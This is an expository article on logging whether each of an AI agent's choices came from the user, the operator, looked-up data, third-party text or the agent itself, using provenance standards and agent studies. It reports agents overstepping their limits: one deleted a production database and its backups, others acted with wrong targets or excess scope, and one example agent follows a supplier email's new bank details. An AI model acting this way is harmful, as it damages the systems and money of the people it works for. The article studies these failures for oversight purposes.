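# Recording which decisions an AI agent made itself and which its user specified

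## Why an agent's log does not show who decided

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, calling it and reading the result until it has finished its task. The user who assigns the task nearly always leaves some decisions open, so the agent has to settle questions such as which file to change, which supplier to order from, or what to do when two rules conflict. Most software that runs agents logs what the agent did, but the log seldom shows which decisions the user made and which the agent made alone. Anyone who has to repair, supervise or answer for the agent's work may need to know this.

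### From one request to many tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments, and ordinary software then runs the tool. A call to an email tool, for example, would include a recipient, a subject line and a body. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model reads the user's request and the context so far, then picks a tool and its arguments. The tool's output goes back to the model, which calls another tool, asks the user a question or gives its final answer. One sentence from the user can lead to dozens of calls, and every argument in every call needs a value, whether or not the user supplied one.

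A request is underspecified, as She and colleagues use the term, when it and its context together do not settle which actions the user wants. This differs from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. For example, "Book the usual room" is underspecified unless the agent can look up last year's bookings.

An agent gets instructions from others besides its user. The company that trained the model has built in rules, and the operator, the company or person who deploys the agent, writes fixed instructions that apply to every task. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) counts Anthropic, operators and end users as the model's "principals". *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026), which calls the operator the "developer", attaches an authority level to each instruction so that the model follows the higher one when two conflict. Neither operators nor users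 can override the hard rules, but other rules are only defaults, and a user who asks for a roast will generally get one despite a default against abuse. So when a user has said nothing on some point, the agent may still have had an instruction about it from someone else.

An agent can also get its task from another agent. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) discuss scientific workflows in which one agent's output becomes another's input, and warn that errors pass from one to the next. An agent that gets its task this way may be unable to tell which parts of the task a person asked for.

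Software engineers had a format for recording long chains of operations before agents existed. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a page from an open-source project for monitoring software, defines a span as a unit of work. Each span has a name, a start and end time, an identifier, its parent span's identifier, and attributes, which are labelled values that an engineer can add freely. Spans with the same trace identifier make up a trace. An agent's whole run can be the outermost span, with a span beneath it for each model call and tool call. Several commercial products now store agent runs in roughly this form.

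OpenTelemetry illustrates attributes with a shopping cart. When a user adds an item, the span can carry the IDs of the user, the item and the cart. In an ordinary web shop, those values are enough to show who chose the item, because the user clicked on it. If the same user tells an agent to buy a kettle, and the agent picks one out of forty and puts it in the cart, the span is the same, including the user's ID. An engineer could add an attribute for who chose the kettle, but would have to think of it and have a way to fill it in.

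### A website that hides the wrong names

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. Nikos, a programmer, is building a website to manage conference papers, and he wants to restrict who can see which details on a paper's page. He types this goal into an ordinary coding agent, which returns a long plan in prose and pseudocode. The plan includes a line that authors should not see who reviewed their papers. Nikos accepts the plan as it stands because that is easiest. He doesn't notice that the agent has chosen single-blind review, in which reviewers still see the authors' names, or that there was a choice to make. In a second version of the story, an assistant asks him directly about reviewers' names, and the question reminds him that he wanted double-blind review all along.

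A perfect log of the first version would contain Nikos's request, the plan, his acceptance, every file edit and every test result, but it would not show who decided on single-blind review.

The edits don't show who chose single-blind review, since the agent would have made the same ones if Nikos had explicitly asked for it or if a standing instruction from the conference had required it. The code works, so there are no errors in the trace to help either. His acceptance is evidence that Nikos decided, and on a strict reading he did approve the policy. But he approved a long document in which the policy took up one line, and he needed to notice that something was missing. The log also has no entry for half of the decision, leaving the authors' names visible to reviewers, because the page already showed those names and the agent left them alone.

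A patient reader could still work out who decided by checking the request and the standing instructions, finding nothing about blinding in either, and concluding that the agent had filled a gap. The choice was discretionary, roughly in the sense that double-blind review would have satisfied the request just as well. This check takes a few minutes for one rule on one page, but for a long run it means comparing every argument of every call with everything that anyone told the agent. The reader must also first think to ask about blinding, which Nikos did not do. Plans written in advance help only partly. Kasibatla and colleagues cite studies in which programmers struggled to check an agent's code against its plan and, after several revisions, lost track of what they had told the agent.

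### Debugging, oversight and accountability

People want to know who decided for different reasons, and the reason affects what the record has to contain.

When someone is debugging, the right fix depends on who made the decision. If Nikos asked for single-blind review, he needs to change his request. If a standing instruction required it, the operator needs to change that instruction, or the next site will have the same fault. If the agent filled a gap, the remedy is a fuller request or an agent that asks. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) describes the same problem in older automated systems, where a bad outcome might come from a sensor's invalid readings, a designer's poor selection of data, or a model applied where it did not belong. Debugging needs a record that links each wrong value to its source and to the step where it entered the run.

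Oversight happens while the agent works, or at least before its work takes effect. A supervisor therefore needs to see the agent's own choices separately from its routine steps, early enough to change them. The agent only needed to tell Nikos, in one line before the build began, that reviewers would see authors' names and that he had not asked for this. That line would have been hard to find in the complete trace that suits a debugger.

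Singh and colleagues define accountability as apportioning responsibility for an occurrence and determining who must explain it. This falls to people and organisations, who may have to answer for machines they control. On this definition, investigators who find that an agent made a decision still have to identify who deployed it and who gave it that much discretion. Accountability therefore needs a record that names the person or organisation behind each instruction and approval, in a form that the other side of a dispute has reason to trust. Singh and colleagues point out that designers and operators may also use such a record to demonstrate that they made the right decisions.

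### Earlier ways of recording decisions

Designers had a related problem decades ago, because a finished building or program does not show the alternatives its makers rejected. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) credits Horst Rittel as the first to advocate, in 1972, that designers systematically document their reasoning as part of their work. Rittel held that there are no objective criteria for when a problem is fully defined or a disagreement is over, so somebody has to use judgement to decide. The record of these decisions, called the design rationale, was a network of issues with the answers the designers had selected and rejected.

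In *Questions, Options, and Criteria* (1991), MacLean, Young and colleagues set out a compact notation for such records. A question identifies an issue, options are possible answers, and criteria are grounds for choosing between them. They meant the notation to help a team reason about a design and the consequences of changing it, and to help the original designers communicate with later maintainers. For the conference site, the question would be what authors and reviewers may learn about each other. The options would be open, single-blind and double-blind review, and one criterion might be fairness to unknown authors. This format makes the choice hard to miss because it shows the option the agent passed over next to the one it took, whereas an action log has no place for options not taken. Aporia, the assistant in the second version of Nikos's story, uses this notation for the questions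 it puts to programmers.

Fischer and colleagues thought it undesirable for design rationale to account for all reasoning, since that would divert too many resources from designing. An agent can write such notes with little effort, but a person still has to read them. None of the notation's three elements identifies who made the choice, which hardly mattered when the designers wrote the rationale themselves.

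The question of who did what got a standard vocabulary in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets standards for the web. The model, PROV for short, describes provenance, the record of where a thing came from and what went into producing it, with three core types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity occurs over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities.
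- An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for another agent's activity.

In PROV, an agent can be a person, a company or a running program, so the term is much broader than "AI agent". PROV also has a delegation relation, in which one agent acts on behalf of another and the second keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics and retrieves the chart's provenance. She learns that Derek combined a government dataset with a list of regions, drew the chart from the result, and acted on behalf of his employer, Chart Generators Inc. Suppose the error is in the list of regions. Betty can trace it to Derek's step and from Derek to the company, but she cannot tell whether the company gave him the list or he chose it himself.

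Yolanda Gil, later an editor of the primer, raised this limit in a proposal to the W3C working group in November 2011. She described a longer chain, in which a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. She wrote that all of them are responsible in some way, but that the record does not make explicit who bears responsibility or to what degree. She suggested that an extension could add this where people needed it, for example to establish legal responsibility. The published standard uses the example of a student who puts up a web page about a department. W3C notes that it may not matter which student did it, but it may matter a great deal that the department told the student to do so. PROV can record that, but delegation covers an activity as a whole, and the department may have asked for the page without having any view on the photograph at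 the top of it. One could attach the department's instructions as a plan, PROV's term for a set of steps that an agent intends to carry out. But PROV does not specify what a plan contains, so a reader would still have to compare the plan with the page.

PROV also allows an activity to use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. If a painter mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. A language model's input typically includes the user's request at every step, so in PROV's terms every tool call comes from an activity that used the request. But the request may not have settled anything about the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, similarly notes that a tool's output can influence an agent's decision without justifying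 it.

Singh and colleagues proposed "decision provenance", which records the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its flow-on effects, both when people design a system and when it runs. They were thinking of connected devices and smart cities, where data passes through many organisations' systems and becomes invisible at each boundary. A faulty sensor in one place can cause disruption elsewhere with no evident link. In that setting, "who" mostly means which organisation ran the component that failed. Nikos can easily find out which company ran the agent that edited his website, but that doesn't tell him whether the agent chose the edits itself, because it would have made the same ones on his orders.

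*PROV-AGENT* extended these ideas to language models. Souza and colleagues made the AI agent a subtype of PROV's agent and linked each tool run to the model calls behind it, including their prompts, responses and model settings. They applied the scheme to a workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for metal 3D printing, which builds a part layer by layer. A physics model predicts the results of several control decisions for the next layer, an analysis routine scores them, and an agent that calls GPT-4o picks one. Each pick informs the next, for up to thousands of layers, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. An engineer can use the resulting graph to find which inputs led to a pick and which later outputs it affected.

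The graph attributes every one of these picks to the agent, which bases them on the user's guidance, the scores and its own earlier picks. If a scientist had told the agent to take the highest score every time, the scientist would have made the decision in advance, but the graph would still attribute the picks to the agent. An engineer would have to read the prompt for that layer to find out who decided.

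## Deciding what counts as the agent's own choice

To separate the printing agent's own picks from the scientist's, an engineer needs a rule for telling them apart. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, supplies most of one. Wu studies programs that a language model writes from a short request, and wants to list the choices that the model made without reporting them. Wu calls these implicit assumptions. An implicit assumption is a proposition that meets three conditions:

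- The request does not state it.
- The program behaves as if it were true.
- At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but would give a meaningfully different program.

Wu considers two programs meaningfully different if their observable behavior differs on at least one input that the request does not exclude.

In one of Wu's examples, the request is for a system that checks users' credentials and returns a session token. The model's program hashes passwords with MD5, which attackers can now break, and keeps its list of sessions in memory, where a restart would erase it. Neither choice was in the request, and a program with a stronger hash and a database would also have satisfied it. Even a seven-line program that finds two numbers adding up to a target contains such choices. It returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, and an empty list if no pair exists.

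An agent takes a series of actions, of which writing a program may be only one, and it takes instructions from other people as well as the user. With those changes, Wu's definition can be adapted to cover discretionary choices, which are choices the agent made where its instructions allowed at least one materially different alternative. A specified decision is one that the user's instructions settle, so that any other choice would disobey them. Both definitions depend on what the instructions left open, not on whether the model weighed the alternatives, so a reader can apply them without knowing what went on inside the model.

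### Testing the definition on hard cases

Whether the user stated a detail is too literal a test by itself. If a user tells an agent to invite all four members of a committee without naming them, the agent looks up the names and has nothing to decide. Wu's definition still classifies this case correctly, because only one list of names would satisfy the request.

Unstated conventions are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls them "background desiderata", standards that users might not mention even if asked about their goals. For example, a programmer probably wants Claude to stay with the programming language already in use. It seems better to say that a user who is working in Python has thereby specified it, because an answer in another language would fail the request, read in its context, and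 the user would call it a mistake. On a literal reading of Wu, staying with Python would be the agent's assumption, since the request named no language and another might have done the job.

This reading needs a limit, or an agent could pass off almost anything as what the user wanted. Anthropic warns Claude against making too many assumptions about what users "really" want. One reasonable limit is to count a convention as specified only if the agent can point to evidence for it, such as the project's existing files, and people who know the field would agree on it. Nikos's website does not meet the second condition. His agent had no agreed convention to follow, because some conferences use single-blind review and others double-blind.

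Some choices have no effect the user will see. The model found its two numbers with a hash map, a lookup table that takes more memory than comparing every pair but much less time. Wu counts this as an assumption. Yet both methods can return the same answer, so the choice meets Wu's test only if speed and memory count as observable behaviour. They clearly should for a list of ten million numbers, but it hardly matters for a list of ten. The MD5 choice is similar, because users log in just as easily either way and the difference appears when somebody steals the stored passwords.

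An alternative is materially different if someone affected by the task could have reason to prefer it. They might prefer its result, its cost, how quickly it can be done, how little data it exposes or how easily it can be undone. The order in which an agent opens two files normally doesn't meet this test, but the choice between paying a supplier today and paying on the due date does, even though the supplier receives the same amount.

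An agent's surroundings can also remove alternatives. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a parcel to a village that only one courier serves. Several couriers would satisfy the request as worded, so by Wu's definition, which mentions only the request, the agent has assumed something. It is odd to call this a choice, since no other courier was available. For agents, an alternative should count only if it was open at the time, given the agent's tools and permissions. Even so, the agent could nearly always have stopped and told the user. If the one courier charges $200, the agent had no choice of courier but did decide to go ahead at that price. If the agent could use only one courier because the operator had connected only that courier's booking system, then the operator determined which courier was used.

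Wu's remaining condition is that the program behaves as if the assumption were true. This is useful for agents because it covers things the agent left unchanged. Nikos's agent made no edit concerning authors' names, but the finished site behaves as if reviewers may see them. The condition also excludes assumptions that the code doesn't reflect. When Wu had models list the assumptions in finished code, one model included that login tokens expire after an hour, though the code had no expiry.

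People can apply the definition fairly consistently, at least in easy cases. Wu and a second developer independently checked 111 candidate assumptions and agreed on 110. But a language model had already selected the candidates because they seemed to fit the definition, so there can't have been many hard cases.

### Six sources instead of two

The obvious way to record the result is to mark each choice "user" or "agent". A rule from the operator fits neither label. Nor does an account number from a database, which the user never mentioned and the agent had no freedom to vary. If a supplier's email asks for payment into a new bank account and the agent complies, "agent" is accurate as far as it goes, but it hides the supplier's part, or the part of whoever was posing as the supplier. A record should separate at least six sources:

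- The user's words: the request, and anything the user adds during the run.
- The user's later confirmation: a particular point that the agent raised and the user then settled.
- Standing instructions: the operator's system prompt, a project's instruction file, or a published rule of the company that trained the model.
- Data the agent looked up: facts the task calls for, such as a price or an address.
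- Third-party text: the words of somebody with no authority over the agent, for example on a web page or in a customer's email.
- The agent itself: whatever none of the others settles.

The agent's own choices include habits from training. A model may write cheerful emails because of how a company trained it, but if no instruction or published rule requires cheerfulness, the tone counts as the agent's choice because there is no other source to record.

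Anthropic tells Claude to treat documents, search results and tool call results as information, even when they contain instructions. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take that fact into account and act on its principals' guidance. On this view, third-party text can supply a value, but the decision to use it belongs to the agent or the user. In the supplier case, the bank account number came from the email, and the agent decided to trust the email, unless the user had said to follow the email's payment instructions. The record should include both facts, because someone debugging wants to know where the wrong number came from, while a supervisor is more likely to worry that the agent trusts the emails it receives.

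The line between data and third-party text is not sharp, since a customer database may contain notes that customers typed themselves. The classification depends on how the agent used the entry, not on which table it was stored in. For example, a postcode from the database is data, but a delivery note reading "please also send my neighbour one" is third-party text.

### An invented example: refunding Ms Ortiz

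In this invented example, an employee of an online shop tells an agent, "Refund Ms Ortiz for the damaged lamp and write to her." The employee is the user and the shop is the operator. Under the shop's standing instructions, refunds go to the original means of payment. The agent searches the customer database and finds two women called Ortiz, only one of whom has bought a lamp. Her order lists $80 for the lamp and $6 for delivery. The agent refunds $80 to her card, then emails her to apologise for the damage and offer a voucher for 10% off her next order.

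| Item | What the agent did | Source | Open alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chose the Ms Ortiz who had bought a lamp | User's words, with order data to tell the two apart | None |
| Account number | Used 20417, her account at the shop | Data the agent looked up | None |
| Amount | Refunded $80 | Data for the price; the agent for leaving out delivery | Refund $86 |
| Refund method | Paid the money back to her card | Standing instructions | None |
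| Voucher | Offered 10% off her next order | The agent itself | No voucher |

The customer counts as specified, even though the user gave only a surname and a title, because only one person fits the description. If both women had bought lamps and complained, the agent would have had to ask which one the user meant or pick one itself, and picking would have been the agent's own choice.

The amount was the agent's own choice, even though the $80 figure came from the order. The order holds two figures, and "Refund Ms Ortiz for the damaged lamp" could mean the price of the lamp or everything she paid to get it. Nothing in the standing instructions settles which, so the agent had to choose. People are most likely to get this row wrong, because anyone who checks only whether the agent made up the figure will find it in the order.

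The voucher is discretionary because the agent could have left it out and still done everything the user asked. Whether the agent had the authority to issue it is a separate question, and a record should keep the two apart. Lecture slides from UT Austin warn that a vague instruction becomes broad authority, and give the example of an agent that receives the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" together with credentials for the live system. The shop's agent is in a similar but milder position, since it could issue vouchers and nobody had told it not to.

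Small changes to the story would change the labels. If Ms Ortiz had written in her complaint that she expected something for her trouble, the idea of compensation would have come from third-party text, though the agent would still have chosen to act on it and to offer 10%. If the shop's standing instructions had promised a voucher for every damaged item, the voucher would have been the operator's choice. If the user had written "no discounts", offering the voucher would have been disobedience, which falls outside the definition of a discretionary choice. The record should then mark the voucher as a departure from the user's instructions, with the agent as its source.

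### When the user is another agent

Agents often divide a task among other agents, called subagents. Anthropic says that a Claude model directing subagents acts as their operator or user, or both. Whatever the subagents send back counts as information for the directing model, not as instructions.

This means the same decision can get different labels at different levels of delegation. Suppose the shop's agent tells a subagent to write the email, apologise and offer 10% off. In the subagent's trace, the voucher is a specified decision, because leaving it out would disobey the subagent's "user". An auditor who read only that trace would conclude that somebody had ordered the voucher. For the member of staff, it is still an agent's choice, made by the shop's agent.

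The remedy is to label every choice according to whether a person at the top of the chain specified it. When an agent passes on an instruction, it should include the source, so that a subagent told to "offer 10% off" also sees that the discount was the main agent's idea. That label should stay the same however many agents pass the instruction on, since no person specified the discount.

Instructions also get lost between agents. If the user had said "no discounts" and the main agent had left that out, a subagent that offered a voucher would have followed its own instructions but violated the user's, and the fault would lie with the main agent's summary. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* warns that people normally delegate only a limited part of their authority, but without clear limits that authority may grow as it passes through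 a system. If each agent in a chain interprets its instructions a little broadly, the last one may do something nobody above it would have agreed to.

Attribution is simpler when the subagent proposes something to the main agent. If the subagent thinks of the voucher and returns a draft that includes it, the main agent is free to delete it. If it keeps the voucher, both agents contributed to the choice, so the record should name the subagent as the proposer and the main agent as the one that accepted, with no mention of the user.

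### Whether approval makes a choice the user's

Suppose the shop's software shows the user the refund and the full email before anything goes out, and the user clicks "Approve". Does that approval make the voucher the user's choice?

There is a good case that approving the email makes the voucher the user's decision, since the user could have struck it out and didn't. Most people would think less of a manager who signed a letter drafted by an assistant and later disowned its second paragraph. The UT Austin slides recommend that agents prepare the exact action and people release it when it has serious consequences, which makes little sense unless releasing an action makes it at least partly the person's decision. The definition of a specified decision also supports this view, because once the user has approved that email, an agent that sent a different one would be disobeying. It would also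 be strange if approval never transferred a decision to the user. A researcher who asks an agent for three methods, reads up on them and picks one has surely decided on the method, even though she thought of none of them.

The first argument against counting a click as the user's choice is that the user may not have noticed the decision. Nikos "decided" on single-blind review only in the sense that he had not objected. In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe how their team built an AI model with the help of agents, and they worry that people may become reviewers who can only say "yes" and whose involvement is a placebo. Many of their own researchers ran agents in modes that skip requests for permission, so that long runs would not stall. They concede that convenience, rather than a deliberate decision about authority, determined in practice what the agents could do without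 asking. Counting a click as the user's choice also creates a bad incentive, because an operator could then make all its agent's choices the user's by adding buttons.

A manager who signs a letter must answer for it, but the signature does not show who thought of the second paragraph or whether the manager read it. Similarly, a user's approval settles what the agent may do but is poor evidence of who decided. A record should therefore list the approval next to the source of the decision and never replace the source with it. After the user clicks to approve the voucher, the record should still list it as the agent's choice, along with the user's approval and the time of that approval.

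The label "user's later confirmation" should apply only if the software named the particular point, showed at least one alternative, and let the user refuse that point without refusing everything else. "Add a 10% voucher, yes or no?" meets these conditions, but "Send this email?" does not. This is a little unfair to a careful user who read the whole email and liked the voucher, but it is the safer error. If the record wrongly attributes the choice to the agent, somebody may recheck a voucher that was fine, whereas probably nobody will check a voucher wrongly attributed to the user.

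### How many choices to count

The table for Ms Ortiz has five rows, but the agent also chose nearly every word of the email. A record like this has to leave out choices below some level of importance. Wu found an average of 3.8 assumptions per task in programs that averaged about eleven lines, and at that rate a coding agent would produce thousands in a day's work. Wu compares the entries with architectural decision records, short documents in which software architects write down a major decision, its alternatives and its consequences. Architects write these by hand, so they keep to the large decisions. Generating the entries automatically removes that limit, but people still have to read them.

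A workable rule is to make a separate entry for anything that somebody might want to change by itself. The voucher gets its own entry because the user could want the email without it. The choice between "Dear Ms Ortiz" and "Hello Ms Ortiz" doesn't need one unless the shop is unusually formal.

How much the agent decided also depends on what counts as one decision. If the refund is a single decision, the user made it, but if it is five, the user specified only one of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) deals with this by reporting planning and execution decisions separately. A model read about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and listed the meaningful decisions in each. It classed decisions such as which approach to take and what counts as done as planning, and decisions such as which files to change and what code to write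 as execution. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A single combined figure would have depended largely on how many small execution decisions the model listed.

Like all two-label schemes, the method has the weakness that it must record a rule in a project's instruction file as either the user's or Claude's. It is also hard to check. Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth for evaluating a classifier.

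### Asking people who decided

Guo and colleagues collected 769 task records from 56 participants in the development of their own model. They asked the participants who did the work, rather than managed it, to attribute decisions about goals or scope, methods or parameters, and acceptance criteria. For each decision, they asked separately who had proposed the option and who had selected it. This form of graded attribution seems more useful than a score such as "60% agent", because someone can check who proposed an option and who selected it.

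Agents proposed 64.6% of the 567 decisions on methods or parameters. This includes 55.4% in which a human selected the agent's proposal and 9.2% in which the agent also made the final choice. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of the 567 decisions, as well as for 93.4% of goals and 81.9% of acceptance criteria. Recording only who proposed each decision would therefore suggest that agents ran the methods side of the project, while a record of final choices alone would suggest they had little say in it.

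These numbers come from participants' own accounts of their own project, and the paper's appendices do not include the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether "selected" means that a person compared several options or merely let the agent carry on. A more serious problem is that people can report only the decisions they noticed. Guo and colleagues also found that, in a group of 22 participants, the median number of agent actions between one human prompt and the next rose from 11.0 to 28.5 within four weeks. Many of those actions must have involved small choices of method that no person saw. These choices would be missing from the survey, so the 85.5% figure probably describes the decisions that people remember having had a part in. The human share of all decisions about methods is likely to be lower.

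People can also misremember whether an idea was their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants had to say whether each idea had been their own or had come with AI support. When they had done everything alone, they were right 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence themselves, they usually claimed the idea as their own and were right only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

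Writing a sentence about plastic waste is very different from running experiments. People also did better, at 79.3%, when the chatbot had helped with both the idea and the sentence, which is closer to ordinary work with an agent because an agent usually carries out its own suggestions. But a researcher who takes an agent's idea and works on it by hand is in much the same position as the participants who did worst. If some respondents to the *Atria Dawn* survey made the same mistake, agents proposed more than 64.6% of the methods.

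## Capturing what the user specified

People often misremember who had an idea, so a record has to capture the user's instructions while the work is going on. Whether a choice was discretionary also depends on whether the instructions allowed an alternative, and nobody can tell that without knowing exactly what the instructions were when the agent acted.

A user's instructions are seldom all in one place. For Ms Ortiz's refund, they were one sentence from an employee, the shop's standing rules and anything the employee typed later. Software can save these as they are. It can also ask the user to provide a written specification, approve a plan, answer questions or sign a set of limits. The result is fuller than the original request, but the agent often drafts part of it, so the agent's own choices can be mistaken for the user's.

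### Saving prompts and standing instructions

The simplest method is to save everything the agent received, word for word: the request, later messages, attached files, the operator's system prompt and any instruction files in the project. Standing instructions also need version numbers because operators change them. Suppose the shop decides on Tuesday to give refunds as store credit. An auditor who reads the new rule on Friday will conclude that the agent disobeyed when it refunded Ms Ortiz's card on Monday. To prevent this, the software can store a hash of each instruction file with every run. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It can confirm which version was in force but can't restore a deleted one, so the shop also has to keep the old files.

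The model may also read something different from what the user sent. Agent software often shortens a long conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, which can lose an instruction, as a handover between agents can. An investigator can discover the loss only if the log holds both the original messages and the summary.

Saved prompts are the best evidence of what the user asked for, but they have all the gaps that the user left.

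### Which details to pin down first

Some gaps do much more harm than others. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or undoing a faulty release. They based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

Each family has 32 versions of the prompt, which combine four levels of clarity about the intended action with four levels of precision about its target. At the least precise level, the prompt identifies the target only by a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several candidates. The prompt also places the task on either a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would affect other people and be hard to undo. The files, the tools and the correct action are the same in all 32 versions, so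 any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

Ji and colleagues gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five combinations of agent software and model, with requests for permission turned off. Ordinary programs then compared the system before and after each run. A run had a wrong target if the agent changed some other object, and excess scope if the agent did more than the task needed, for instance by using a command that deleted too much. Depending on the combination, 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent acted had at least one of these faults.

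The table shows how the wording affected those runs. Each cell gives the rate for the clearest wording, then the rate for the vaguest. The last row compares contained systems with shared ones.

| What varied in the prompt | Correct, with no excess | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intended action | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
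| Possible damage | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

The target is the first thing to establish. Vague wording about it did more harm than vague wording about the action, since an agent could often work out what to do once it knew which object the user meant. Part of this effect comes from the design of the test, because an agent that guesses among several candidates will usually miss the one counted as correct. How often the agents guessed is more important. They acted in 70.9% of runs when the prompt named the target exactly, and in 59.5% when it was vaguest.

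The possible damage had almost no effect on whether the agents acted or how well they acted. A user therefore can't rely on an agent to take more care with a live system, and has to write the limit down. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working in a test environment. Its instructions did not enforce that boundary, and it deleted the production database and its backups.

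Even when the user named an exact target, 31.4% of the runs in which agents acted had excess scope. The rates were highest for deployment and infrastructure tasks, at 59.8% and 77.2%, compared with at most 37.6% for other kinds of task. In these tasks, many services share the same controls, so changing one setting can affect them all. For shared systems, it seems sensible to specify what the agent must leave alone as well as what it should change.

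The models in the experiment, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The target is more likely to remain important, because even a much better model can't identify which of four branches the user meant if nothing in its surroundings indicates which one.

These results also suggest a layout for the saved instructions. Each task could have a line for the target, one for the action and one for the limits, left blank wherever the user gave nothing. The blanks would show, before the run, where the agent would have to choose.

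### Written specifications and approved plans

A written specification settles more of the decisions that a request leaves open before the work starts. If the user writes it, its contents count as the user's words, just as the request does. But few users want to write a long one, and agents now write many specifications. Those written by agents are only proposals until a person has gone through them.

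In plan approval, the agent reads the request, proposes what it will do, and waits for the user to accept before it changes anything. Claude Code has a mode for this. An approved plan shows clearly what the agent may do and makes later departures easy to spot, but it is a poor record of what the user specified, because the agent wrote nearly all of it.

Software can partly distinguish the user's decisions from the agent's by saving the request and the plan's full history, since the final plan alone doesn't show who decided what. If neither the request nor another instruction settles a line in the first draft, that line is the agent's choice. If the user rewrites it, the new wording is the user's, but if the user accepts the plan without changing the line, it remains the agent's choice, with the user's approval.

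Users also approve long plans without reading them properly. In a study by Kasibatla and colleagues, one programmer later said of a plan from Claude Code, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests for permission. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine, but Anthropic responded by adding a mode that asks less often, to deal with what it called approval fatigue. When a user approves almost everything, an investigator can infer little from an approval about any single line of a plan.

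### Aporia's Decision Bank

Aporia, the assistant in the second version of Nikos's story, takes the open points out of the plan and asks about them one by one. It keeps the answers in a list called the Decision Bank. Kasibatla and colleagues built it as an extension to a code editor, and it works as follows:

1. Nikos types in his goal. An agent reads the code and writes yes-or-no questions about the design, which Aporia shows him five at a time.
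2. He opens one, which asks whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Aporia displays reasons for each answer and links to the relevant code.
3. He clicks "yes" and adds a comment that reviewers should not see authors' names either.
4. His answer becomes an entry in the Decision Bank, where he can edit or withdraw it. He also adds a decision that Aporia had not asked about, which is that administrators can always see everything.
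5. Another agent turns each entry into a group of tests, with short comments in plain English.
6. When Nikos thinks the list is complete, he tells Aporia to build the feature. An agent changes the code and runs the tests, and Nikos then tries out the site with the Decision Bank as his checklist.

His answers to these separate questions count as a user's later confirmation. The entry about administrators is stronger evidence because he both proposed and selected it. Kasibatla and colleagues could distinguish answers from unprompted entries in their usage data, and a permanent record should preserve that difference.

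The tests tie each decision to the code, so a program can check months later whether the site still follows it. But the bank can't hold decisions that no test can check, such as a preference for simple code.

### What 14 programmers did with it

Kasibatla and colleagues tested Aporia with 14 programmers, six professionals and eight students. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools ran the same model, and the order of tools and tasks varied. One task was to control who could see which details of a paper, and the other was to give administrators a ranked list of suitable reviewers. Afterwards, the participants described the policies the code enforced without looking at it, and the researchers compared each description with the code.

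Participants made 2.99 times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. A higher count was to be expected, because Aporia kept asking questions and every answer counted as a decision. For Claude Code, the researchers divided participants' messages into decisions by hand, which they acknowledge was partly subjective.

The comparison with the code is better evidence. When participants used Aporia, an average of 4.7% of the policies they described did not match the code, compared with 12.1% when they used Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open a paper's PDF. Participants described about as many policies with each tool, so the lower error rate with Aporia did not come from describing fewer.

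The researchers also counted behaviours that were in the code but that participants never described. For example, one participant's code sorted the reviewers alphabetically, but the description didn't mention order. Participants may have known about some of these behaviours and forgotten to write them down, but the count would also include any choices that only the agent made. The average was 1.71 per participant with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.124). So there is fair evidence that the Decision Bank helped people know what they had decided, but only weak evidence that it reduced the number of decisions the agent made without their noticing.

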